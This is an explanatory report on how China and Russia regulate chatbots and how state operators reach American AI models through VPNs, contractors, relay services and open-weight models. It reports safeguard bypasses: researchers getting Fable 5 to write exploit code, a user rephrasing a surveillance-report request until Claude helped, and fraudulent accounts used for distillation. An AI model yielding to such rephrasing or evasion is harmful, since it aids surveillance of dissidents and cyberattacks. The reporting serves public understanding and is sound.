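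The effect on Americans depends largely on what they ask chatbots. Roughly half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew figures that Drozdiak cites. Fewer people rely on them for news. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites 2026 Reuters Institute figures of 10 per cent of people worldwide and 17 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Someone who asks about cryptocurrency mining in Ukrainian power plants has probably already seen the claim, so the chatbot confirms it rather than introducing it. That could still do harm, since people often ask because they have doubts. AI companies could show how common such questions are by publishing aggregate data on what users ask.

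### Did any of this change votes?

The best evidence on votes predates generative AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at the height of Russia's 2016 campaign, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week and, by one estimate, reached 126 million people on Facebook. That estimate does not measure how closely people read the posts.

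*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady and colleagues, 2023) used better data, linking repeated surveys of the same Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian accounts. People who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most, and many of them would presumably have voted for Trump anyway. Posts by American politicians and news media vastly outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

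That result covers only Twitter, not Facebook or Russia's leaks of hacked emails, and it can't rule out a very small effect. Still, it's a reason not to infer influence from large view counts.

Nobody has published a comparable study of AI content in the 2024 or 2026 elections. Such a study would need a reasonably complete list of the foreign posts, a record of which voters saw them, and those voters' opinions before and after. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of AI from that of the rest of the operation. For example, one of Storm-1516's 2024 videos featured a paid actor but was spread through AI-written websites. If it had changed someone's vote, it would be unclear how much of the change was due to AI.

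Drozdiak points out that foreign operators may want to shift opinion on a broad subject such as aid to Ukraine, with no particular race in mind. Election results are a poor measure of that kind of shift. If an operation does target one race, a swing of a few tenths of a point could decide it but would be far too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

### Does low engagement mean low threat?

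Most of the exposed operations got little attention, but this may be partly because investigators mostly catch the weaker ones. DC Weekly, for example, left its model's notes in published articles, which a more careful operator would have deleted. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only the prompts people give their own models. Wack and colleagues expect improvements in AI to make future campaigns harder to track.

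But a large audience also makes an operation easier to notice. The Talarico video drew researchers' attention within about a day because so many people were watching it. It seems unlikely that an operation could openly reach millions of Americans unnoticed. Undetected operations are more likely to use less visible methods, such as private conversations or a persona that spends months in a small online group. These methods are closer to the conditions in which AI persuaded people best in experiments, so they could have a large effect on each person while reaching very few.

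Operators' own records offer a partial check on the argument that successful operations go undetected, because they cover posts that nobody caught. In the Chinese status reports that OpenAI found, one unit recorded that hardly any of its posts drew much response. Other teams may do better, but the argument needs some evidence of this kind, because no evidence could count against it if every failed operation were treated as a sign that better ones are hidden.

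Persuasion may also not be the goal. An operator who wants to flood a conversation, or to make people doubt everything they read, doesn't need any particular post to be believable. Iran's reported aim in the midterms fits that description, and engagement with individual posts can miss part of such an effect. But people still have to see the posts for this to work. Americans also have plenty of domestic reasons to distrust their institutions, and nobody has measured how much foreign AI content adds to that distrust.

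If the operators want to create distrust, exaggerating the threat helps them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that the people running Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can reduce trust in accurate news too. Publicity can also give a failed campaign an audience. X's announcement about the Chinese data centre bots probably reached far more people than the bots did.

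## What AI tools may people in China and Russia use?

People in China and Russia can use generative AI, and hundreds of millions of Chinese people do. China blocks the leading American chatbots and makes companies register and filter the domestic ones. Russia's first law on large AI models took effect in September 2026, after the government dropped a proposed ban on foreign models. A month later, several of the rules the law depends on were still missing.

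### Neither country has a general ban

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. That was more than a third of the population and about twice as many as six months earlier, and the number has probably grown since. Most users choose Chinese products, such as ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek.

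Russians have domestic chatbots too, including GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and Alice, from the technology company Yandex. They can also use Chinese ones.

Both countries place most of their restrictions on companies. In China, a company must satisfy regulators before it offers a chatbot, but citizens need no permit to use one.

### China's block on foreign services

China's national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, blocks ChatGPT and other leading American chatbots. Under Article 20 of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law. American companies also keep Chinese users out, so lifting the government's block would not be enough to give people access.

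Many people get around both barriers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes how they use VPNs, foreign phone numbers and foreign payment methods to open ChatGPT accounts. This may be getting harder. According to leaked documents reported by HRIC (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in China, the Great Firewall has become much better at recognising which VPN someone is using.

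Foreign companies can still sell AI products in China if the products run on a domestic model. HRIC reports that Apple won approval to launch its AI features there on the condition that it use Alibaba's Qwen in them and work with Baidu, a search company that already follows the censorship rules.

### The 2023 Measures and who they leave out

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the political system, damages the country's image or promotes separatism, as well as content such as pornography and ethnic discrimination.

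A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn them, limit what they can do or close their account, and keep records.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A university laboratory can therefore train a model that discusses forbidden subjects, and a bank can give its staff a model that no regulator has reviewed, without violating the Measures.

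The article doesn't mention police units or propaganda departments. But a model that a police team runs on its own machines, as the Chinese status reports described, isn't a service to the public, and neither is a tool that writes posts for Americans. Both appear to fall outside the Measures, although laws on state secrets, data and computer crime still apply. The exemption also helps ordinary businesses and researchers, so it isn't evidence that the drafters had influence operations in mind.

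### Registration

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. The phrase is vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The CAC had registered more than 300 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

China now also has separate rules for AI services that imitate a human companion. According to Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

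These rules can take away tools people already use. In *'I still miss him'*, Fu (2026) reported that millions of Chinese users had lost their AI boyfriends overnight. Those users weren't trying to discuss politics, and they probably felt this restriction more than any rule about what a chatbot may say about the Communist Party.

### The security standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains in detail how a company can show that its chatbot is acceptable, which the Measures don't do. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

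ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* counts 31 risks in its appendix, in five categories:

- violations of "core socialist values", which include subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- unreliable answers in fields where accuracy matters a great deal, such as medicine

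Only the first category is mainly political. Most of the others resemble categories in European and American companies' own safety policies. The Chinese word in the standard's title, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security", so it can cover both protecting a patient from bad medical advice and protecting the Party from criticism.

The company must check its training data, model and filters. The standard largely repeats a February 2024 technical document, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

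| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a list of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a separate list of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

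The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which it has to keep up to date.

The last test in the table keeps a company from passing the one before it by training its chatbot to refuse every question about China, which would satisfy the censors but make the product useless. The list of questions that a chatbot should answer has to include China's political system, history and culture, so the chatbot has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

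The pass marks leave some room for error. A model that refuses 285 of the 300 forbidden questions passes, even though it answers the other 15. A chatbot that performed exactly that well and got 100,000 such questions a day would answer 5,000 of them, unless the keyword filter blocked them first. This is one reason companies need both a trained model and a filter.

ChinaTalk notes that the standard is "recommended", not legally binding. But a company has good reason to follow it, because regulators must be satisfied with its security assessment before it can register. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, says the 2024 document sets a clear standard for that assessment. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

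### Labels on AI content

China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Some labels are visible, such as a line of text on a picture, and others are hidden in the file's data, where a platform's software can read them. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the material is AI-generated. If it finds only signs of AI, it must mark the material as suspected of being AI-generated.

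People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

Regulators enforce these rules. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) describes action against ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. The CAC summoned the people responsible, ordered changes and imposed penalties it did not specify.

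The labelling case came during a wider campaign against AI misuse. In July, the CAC announced the results of a first phase that involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September authorities had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

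Xinhua, a state news agency, doesn't break down the removals by subject. The published examples concern impersonation of public figures, sexual content and harm to children. The campaign also targeted "false information", a category that can include both hoaxes and true reports that embarrass officials.

### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a student in Chengdu wants to know what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Companies don't publish their keyword lists or training filters, so parts of this example are inferred from the standard.

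1. **A foreign chatbot.** The student tries ChatGPT, and the page doesn't load. With a VPN and an account opened with a foreign phone number, they could get a full answer. Most people would probably not go to this trouble for one question.
2. **The training data.** They open a Chinese chatbot instead. Its developer has checked samples of the training data for political risks and has probably removed many accounts of the killings. Some may remain, since an enormous collection of text will mention the event in ways that a filter misses.
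3. **The question.** The date is an obvious candidate for the keyword list. If it is there, the company's software can return a stock reply before the model sees the question. The student might get past this filter by describing the event without the date or the name of the square.
4. **The model.** The question probably resembles some on the company's list of those to refuse, so developers will have trained the model to avoid it.
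5. **The answer.** If the model answers anyway, another filter can check the text and remove it.
6. **Sharing it.** If the student gets an answer and posts it, it needs an AI label. The label won't protect the post, because social media platforms censor this subject whether a person or a machine wrote about it.

That last layer can affect discussion of subjects far removed from politics. In July 2026 England beat France 6–4 in the World Cup's third-place match, and "64" is a common way to refer to 4 June. HRIC noticed that a state broadcaster's video about the match had 197,000 likes but only 80 comments, which it took as a sign that censors were controlling the comments.

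A researcher at the same university could legally use an unregistered in-house model, but would still have to be careful about what they published.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

HRIC also asked Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model did not answer and suggested another topic. It did the same when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, but it gave a direct and detailed evaluation of Donald Trump.

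This is a clear example of political censorship, but a handful of questions can't show how common it is. In a broader comparison published in early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models the same questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Some of the models they tested are now several generations old.

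A model's refusal to answer doesn't by itself prove that a government ordered it. HRIC describes a July 2026 study in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten leading models from several countries to produce political criticism. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about more permissive countries. Some would criticise British or American leaders but not Chinese ones.

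The 34 per cent isn't a measure of Chinese censorship, because some of those ten models came from outside China. The Oversight Board's result could partly reflect the models' training data, since people publish less criticism in countries that punish it. Companies may also be cautious about foreign laws. Deliberate censorship is a much more likely explanation for Chinese models, because the written standard instructs companies to test for refusals.

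Refusals are also easier to notice than slanted answers, because a student knows that something is missing when a chatbot changes the subject but may not when it gives a fluent official account.

### Action against relay services

Many Chinese programmers want American models because those models write better code, according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. Programmers can get access through relay services, whose operators open or buy ChatGPT and Claude accounts in bulk, pass customers' requests through a server abroad, and take payment in yuan. Starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), according to China News Weekly (2026), a magazine published by a state news agency. A factory worker with no programming background set one up by following online instructions.

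Chinese police have detained at least one relay operator, according to state media. In May 2026 a man known online as "Guapi" announced that he was closing his relay in Shanghai. He said police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models, and that he was out on bail and expected a conviction. China News Weekly also reported the detention. Thirty-seven days is normally the longest Chinese police can hold a suspect before prosecutors must approve a formal arrest.

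The news frightened other operators, and some closed their services. One operator told the magazine that his suppliers had begun to demand a business licence, which requires a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital.

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning that some AI relays sold users' data, passed off cheap models as expensive ones, planted malicious code or sent sensitive information abroad without approval. 央视新闻's *警惕"AI中转站"数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), a state television report, carries the text of the warning.

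China News Weekly reported that researchers including Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code.

The ministry acknowledged that relays were cheap and convenient and could get around restrictions on foreign models. It advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove private details from their requests and change their access keys regularly, but it didn't tell them to stop using relays or threaten to punish them.

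Relay operators face much more legal risk. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China News Weekly that courts might treat bypassing a foreign company's access controls as breaking into a computer system. The operator of a medium-sized relay, with more than 10,000 users and 500,000 yuan in monthly sales, could face three to seven years in prison. She saw no fully legal way to resell Claude or GPT in mainland China. One operator disagreed, arguing that sharing an account among customers was legal and that the crimes were acts such as using stolen credit cards.

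One detention and a later safety warning don't amount to a nationwide police crackdown. Markovic (2026) also reported in Help Net Security in September that large numbers of relays were still serving customers in China. The article's headline gives the number as 80,000 and its summary gives it as 10,800, but even the lower figure would mean a busy market.

According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported in November that such resellers advertised openly and took payment through WeChat and Alipay, China's two main payment apps. The authorities could easily find these resellers if they wanted to close every relay.

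### Russia's law on large models

Russia moved to regulate AI later than China did. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, explain that developers already had to follow rules on personal data and content, but no law dealt with the AI industry itself. A first draft law, published in March 2026, was meant to cover the whole field, from individual rights to intellectual property. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised it as badly drafted.

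The law that Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July is much narrower. It took effect on 1 September, and its title describes it as a law to support AI development. It covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and their count is a rough guide to the model's size.

One billion parameters is a low threshold. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop, while one recent version of GigaChat has 702 billion. The European Union's guidelines are instead based mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The Russian law also covers large models that foreign companies make available to users in Russia.

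The law creates two kinds of official status, "sovereign" and "national". A developer that qualifies can get state support, a say in AI policy and perhaps a protected market. The conditions for the two largely overlap:

- The developer has to be a Russian legal entity.
- The model has to generate and store its answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.
- The model has to pass an assessment of whether it conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

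The data centre condition may affect users more than the ownership condition. Russian investigators can easily obtain answers stored in Russia, but they would have to go through a foreign legal system to request them from an American company.

### A test for traditional values

A 2022 presidential decree lists the values, which include patriotism, strong families and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". The law has no procedure for testing chatbots for these values. The Ministry of Digital Development is drafting one with the FSB and FSTEC, an agency responsible for technical security and export controls.

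Under the proposal, which Kuteynikov and Popovets describe from Russian press reports, a developer would disclose the model's design and filters. Accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to get past its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. The government and the industry would jointly write the test questions from the decree's list.

Russia's test could end up resembling the Chinese system, with its question lists and pass marks. But China's standard gives companies numerical targets, while the Russian government had not adopted its procedure or set the rules for granting either status by early October 2026. Until it does, nobody can say how strict the test will be, or whether a model would fail for giving an accurate account of the war in Ukraine.

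In Russia, developers who want official status have to pass a test. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe the test as a condition for benefits, not a licence that every chatbot needs. This is a major difference from China, where a public chatbot has to satisfy the regulator before it launches.

### The ban that Russia dropped

In spring 2026, Russian officials proposed restricting or banning foreign AI models. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) warned that this could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless their makers agreed to run them on state-controlled infrastructure.

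The government backed down in June. The newspaper Izvestia (2026), which had seen the revised bill, reported that the bill would not require Russian models in every computer system in the country and that businesses could still choose their technology. According to CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, organisations in sensitive fields that already used foreign AI would have until 2032 to replace it, as long as they stored and processed all the data in Russia.

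A partial ban is still possible. Three days after Izvestia's report, the news agency Interfax (2026) reported that under the bill, the government would decide in which cases people could use only sovereign or national models. It could restrict the requirement to a few places, perhaps ministries and power stations, or gradually extend it to schools and banks without a new law.

### Chinese models under Russian names

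A strict ban would have been difficult for Russia because most of its leading models depend on Chinese ones, as Kuteynikov and Popovets explain.

| Russian developer | Model | What comes from China |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat | The design, modelled on DeepSeek's, with a component in the style of Qwen; Sber says it does the training itself |
| Yandex | YandexGPT 5 Pro | Sber's rival used the trained weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model |
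| T-Bank | T-Pro and T-Lite | Successive versions of Qwen, which T-Bank trained further |
| MTS AI | Cotype | Successive versions of Qwen, which MTS AI trained further |

Sber is the least dependent of the four because it borrowed a published design, which is normal in AI research, and controlled what its model learned by training it itself. The other three started with a model that Alibaba had already trained. They can retrain it to improve its Russian, but some effects of its training in China may remain, possibly including a tendency to avoid discussing Chinese politics.

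A "sovereign" Russian model may still rely on Chinese technology. A Russian company can own the data centre, store every answer in Moscow and pass the values test with a model whose abilities come largely from Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. Because Qwen is open-weight, Alibaba can't switch off the copies that Russian companies already have, but it could stop publishing new versions.

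Russian developers also rely on foreign hardware. Export controls prevent Russia from buying the most advanced Western chips, and its own designs are years away. Its developers use Chinese chips, along with Western ones bought before the controls or smuggled in through other countries. None of the models built on Qwen reaches the top ten, even on leaderboards for Russian-language tasks.

### When the connection fails

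Russia's general internet controls can block access to AI tools without any rule specific to AI. Since 2025 the authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet in various regions, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones, while keeping a list of approved Russian services available. During these shutdowns, people on mobile data can't reach chatbots hosted abroad, but one from an approved Russian company may still work.

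Russia's fines for individuals who deliberately search for "extremist" content are small, at up to 5,000 roubles (about $60). It is less clear what counts as a search when a chatbot looks for the answer to someone's question. That uncertainty could discourage people from asking.

A Chinese regulation from the 1990s allows police to warn people who connect to foreign networks through unapproved channels, and to fine them up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000). The regulation can apply to someone who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT, although most VPN users apparently never face a penalty.

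### The rules by country

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | ChatGPT and other leading American chatbots | No general ban on foreign models; the government can reserve some uses for Russian ones, and mobile shutdowns cut off services hosted abroad |
| Filtered | Training data, questions and answers in chatbots offered to the public | Models that seek official status will face a values test, but the procedure was unfinished in October 2026 |
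| Exempt | Organisations that don't offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Models with fewer than one billion parameters |
| Penalties for users | Account restrictions for illegal use; a warning or a fine of up to 15,000 yuan for using an unapproved VPN | The AI law is about developers; a separate law sets fines of up to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for "extremist" material |

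## Who else withholds these tools, and how do state operators get them anyway?

American AI companies refuse to serve users in China, Russia and Iran, regardless of what those governments allow. State operators get around this by using VPNs, working through contractors, or running open-weight models privately. Ordinary people can try some of the same methods, but they have to pay their own costs and can't count on officials to protect them.

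### What the American companies block

OpenAI did not officially serve China in early 2024, but many developers there used its models through VPNs and other means. That June, the company told them it would start blocking their traffic to its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July and lists North Korea, Iran and Russia as also unsupported. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the block also covered Hong Kong.

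It is unclear why OpenAI acted then. In May it had disclosed cutting off at least five covert influence operations, and the US government was also trying to limit Chinese access to advanced technology.

Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran either, and in September 2025 it began restricting companies by ownership as well as location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. A Singapore start-up owned mostly by a Shanghai company therefore can't use Claude. The rule applies to companies, so it doesn't bar a Chinese citizen who lives in London.

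### The American order of June 2026

For 18 days in 2026, the US government restricted access much more than the companies had. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

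The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from foreigners that they couldn't have got from a Chinese company.

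The government lifted the limits on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Mythos came back more slowly, and in early July only some American organisations had it.

This order had little to do with influence operations. It treated a customer in London the same as one in Beijing, and it did not cover Anthropic's older models, which were the ones state operators had been using.

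### Beijing's limits on its own models

China considered something similar that summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the discussions, describes a month of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. One source said officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Two said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

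On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, a much milder step than the talks had suggested. According to Xinhua and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft mostly regulates the transfer of technology out of the country and leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models.

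| What a Chinese company wants to do | Under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| Install a restricted model on computers abroad | Needs a permit, with an easier process if the company uses its own overseas cloud |
| Release AI technology as open source | Near-automatic permit |
| Export technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
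| Export a large model trained on what China classes as "core data" | Banned |
| Export AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | Banned |

Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once, although the public comment period ran until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open-source models and license their technology overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this. The ministries do not appear to have issued final rules since the comment period closed.

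Under the draft, Americans could keep using DeepSeek's chatbot, and foreign operators could still download Qwen. But the rules would give Beijing a say over future releases, which it could use to withhold a model it considered too dangerous.

### How state operators get access

The simplest route is a VPN. Anthropic found that users at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had reached Claude with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Although they had hidden their locations, they repeatedly told Claude where they were, who employed them and what their job titles were.

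State employees need a VPN even if their own government gives them an unfiltered connection, because the American company still sees an Iranian or Chinese address.

A second route is to hire a contractor. The data centre campaign probably came from a private company working for provincial governments, and Anthropic described a similar arrangement in surveillance. It had medium confidence that a contractor was using Claude to write briefings on dissidents and foreign media for Chinese government clients, working through 15 to 30 or more news articles a day. Using a contractor also makes attribution harder, because the AI company may identify the firm that holds the accounts but not its client.

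Other Chinese offices did the work themselves. Anthropic linked one group of accounts to a city's cyber police and another to a local state security bureau. The bureau wrote a manual on using AI, which included an instruction for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

Operators can avoid the block altogether by using open-weight models, and they can combine these with a hosted model, as a case from Mali shows. A consultant there used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account ended the design help but did not affect the system. An influence operation could likewise use a hosted model to write its software and a private one to write its posts.

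Some state users reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The customers included engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, who thought they were using DeepSeek. Another customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of one person, thinking they were using Kimi. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency also exposed live passwords for a government database.

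Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't check its logs. If its account is accurate, an office that picks a domestic model to keep its work secret may still be sending its files to the United States.

### The same route for an official and a citizen

Suppose a student in Chengdu and a state security officer both use a VPN to open Claude. The student asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the officer, like users in the cases Anthropic described, asks about people who organise commemorations of it.

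Both the student and the officer may be breaking the Chinese rule against unapproved connections. The student is unlikely to be fined, but would have nobody to appeal to if fined, and the question itself could make matters worse. The officer is doing assigned work, and a bureau that writes a manual on prompting Claude evidently isn't hiding the practice from its supervisors. There are also no public reports of China punishing any of the operators whom OpenAI or Anthropic exposed. This suggests that China tolerates the practice, though it doesn't show that officials are legally exempt.

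Unlike the student, who has no state secrets to leak, an officer who pastes internal files into a foreign chatbot may be breaking secrecy laws. Superiors who want the reports may overlook this until something goes wrong.

Contractors are harder to classify. A firm that runs ChatGPT accounts for a provincial government bypasses the same controls as a relay service, whose operator may risk prison. The firm's protection from prosecution probably depends on its client and might end with the contract.

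Money matters more for replacing an account than for getting a single one. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from users who seem to be in an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't provide it. A student who loses an account may give up, but an organisation can open more. Two linked Iranian security units had 16 accounts between them.

State agencies can also do much more with open-weight models than ordinary citizens can, because the most capable models need expensive hardware. An agency can buy the hardware and, if a model avoids political subjects, pay someone to retrain it to discuss them.

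### Why use an American model when Chinese ones are available?

OpenAI called it "ironic" that Chinese operators had used American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not determine why they had done so. The possible reasons below are conjecture.

- **Most operators may already use Chinese models.** The status reports that OpenAI found in February emphasised locally run ones, so the operators who used ChatGPT may be the exceptions.
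- **American models may do the work better.** Alibaba makes Qwen, yet it banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). It would hardly have needed a ban if none of them wanted to use it. That is evidence about programming, however, and a one-line comment about electricity prices doesn't require the best model available.
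- **ChatGPT may have been convenient.** The data centre team also used it to extract usernames, remove links and format worksheets. People who already have a tool open for office work may use it for propaganda too, especially at a small contractor with no server of its own.
- **Chinese chatbots may refuse.** Someone whose job is to write about dissidents could find a chatbot that avoids Chinese politics very inconvenient. But it would have no obvious reason to refuse a cartoon about American power bills. American models refuse as well, although users can sometimes get round this. Claude turned down a request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, then helped after the user rephrased it.
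- **Operators may want to keep their work from Chinese companies.** Chinese providers have to keep records of illegal use and report it. This seems the weakest explanation, since the alternative was to show everything to an American company that publishes reports on influence operations.

The operators OpenAI caught probably used ChatGPT mainly because it was convenient. They seem to have been office workers with quotas and reports to write, and they took few precautions against detection by OpenAI. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's secret rerouting can't explain these cases, because the operators had opened ChatGPT accounts themselves.

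### Who bears the cost of geoblocking?

Anthropic's main argument for its ownership rule is that the Chinese government can compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even abroad and against their employees' wishes. Anthropic also wants to prevent unauthorised distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. Between May and July 2026, it counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to an Alibaba distillation campaign. A geoblock also makes enforcement easier, because Anthropic can ban an account for being in a blocked country without proving what the user was doing.

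Those 151 million exchanges are also evidence that a determined organisation can get past the block. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts and moved to a second set when it lost the first. But the published cases don't include operators who tried and gave up, so they can't show how many the block stops. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep Claude from its competitors, and it said in its 2025 announcement that distillation could help Chinese companies compete with American ones.

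Much of the harm from withholding these tools falls on people who have nothing to do with propaganda. Chinese developers who had built services on OpenAI's models risked losing access to them in 2024. In Hong Kong, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut their bankers off from Anthropic's models in April and June 2026, based on a strict reading of its terms. In the opinion column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) argues that foreigners who lose access will switch to cheaper Chinese models that are good enough. When OpenAI announced its API block, Alibaba and Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai) saw the same opportunity and posted notices encouraging developers to move to their products. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ also reports that the absence of American chatbots has spurred the growth of Chinese ones.

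For individuals, the companies' block probably makes the most difference in Russia. Moscow dropped its proposed ban on foreign models, so when the mobile internet is working, it is mainly OpenAI's policy that keeps ordinary Russians off ChatGPT. In China, the government would still keep most people out even if OpenAI and Anthropic allowed access.

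## Why use these tools abroad and limit them at home?

A state can use generative AI to influence foreigners and restrict it at home without contradicting itself. If the attributions against them are right, China and Russia break rules against foreign interference that they have publicly endorsed, but those rules don't cover domestic limits on chatbots. Political control best explains China's restrictions on its chatbots. Russia's AI law has more to do with building up Russian AI companies, which depend heavily on Chinese models.

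### Is there a contradiction?

Governments often keep powers that they deny to their citizens. For example, police officers with a warrant may tap a phone, which would be a crime for a private citizen. The law is consistent even if the police tap too many phones, because it never implied that nobody should have this power. A government that lets its police write propaganda with AI while it filters the public's chatbots may take a similar view. That makes the policy coherent, but it doesn't make it fair. A wiretap usually needs a judge's approval, and there is no public sign of a comparable check on the Chinese teams that harassed dissidents.

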